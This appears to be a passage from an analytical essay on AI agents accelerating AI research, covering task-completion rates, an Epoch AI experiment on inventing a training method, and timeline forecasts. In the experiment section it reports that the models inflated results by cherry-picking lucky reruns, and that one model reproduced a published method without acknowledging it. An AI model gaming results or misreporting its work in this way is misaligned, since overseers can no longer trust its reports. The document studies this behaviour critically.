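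Steady gains in the share of tasks that agents complete can produce growing gains in research speed. Suppose all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, each finished task saved its full time, and failures wasted no time. The researcher would work 1.3 times as fast as without agents at 23% completion, about 1.9 times as fast at 46%, and 3.2 times as fast at 69%. The true speed-ups are smaller, because people have to check the results and clean up failures, and they don't delegate everything. Still, research could accelerate in this way even if improvements in the models didn't get larger.

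The pattern does not hold if some kinds of work stay hard to automate, because that work takes up a growing share of the remaining time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

This unevenness also bears on an exception that *The Curve of Capability* makes to its rule. Human brains only tripled in size over five or six million years, yet people went from almost no symbolic thought to mastery of the world. The essay explains this jump by proposing that our ancestors were already highly capable in other ways and filled in one missing ability. It argued that AI could not make such a jump because no important area had been neglected. Research agents in 2026, however, have large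 gaps alongside great strengths. If one weak skill is holding back the rest, fixing it could bring a sudden gain, but nobody knows whether there is one such skill or many.

Measures of activity are harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI's experimenters each ran more experiments than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but The Rundown AI notes that they also had more computing power. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgment. Those interviewed said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

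### Whether models can invent a training method alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested the whole research process rather than separate tasks. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

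GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. A more generous estimate is 35%, but only the lower figure accounts for its method making training much slower. The method also seems to have relied on techniques the model had already learned. In the full report, Owen puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A loop that relied on such reports would keep useless changes. If people have to check every claim, they lose much of the time the AI saved.

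Newer models did better but still fell short of SDPO, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

This result covers one research problem, and the two models that had to invent a method are no longer the latest. It is also compatible with METR's, because a model that can't complete a research project alone can still make a laboratory much faster if people choose the direction, notice when an approach isn't working and leave the rest to the model. But whether the model still needs people matters for the copy-modify-evaluate argument, because a loop that runs at the speed of its human participants can't accelerate indefinitely.

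### Forecasts and the assumption behind them

METR's assessment led some forecasters to expect much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the new forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the member with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

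Such short forecasts depend on the acceleration compounding, so that each increase in speed leads to another. Cotra says that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project extrapolates that kind of growth. The preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts with the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and subtracts 1 to leave only the extra speed. It then estimates how long that extra speed takes to double and continues the trend until AI can replace the programmers. The forecast will prove too early if scarce computing power, work that AI still does badly, or something else stops the trend first. Salvaggio is sceptical of such short timelines and cites an experiment in which agents working on unpublished research questions did not change course when an approach was obviously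 failing.

Total progress depends heavily on whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose research now runs at twice its old pace, and the gain over the old pace doubles every six months. Research then runs at 2 times the old pace for the first half-year, and at 3, 5 and 9 times for the next three. Those two years produce as much progress as nine and a half years at the old pace. If research stays at twice the old pace, the same two years produce four years' worth.

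After one year, research would be running at five times the old pace on the first path and still at twice that pace on the second. Even an assessment as uncertain as METR's, which allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3, could distinguish the two paths.
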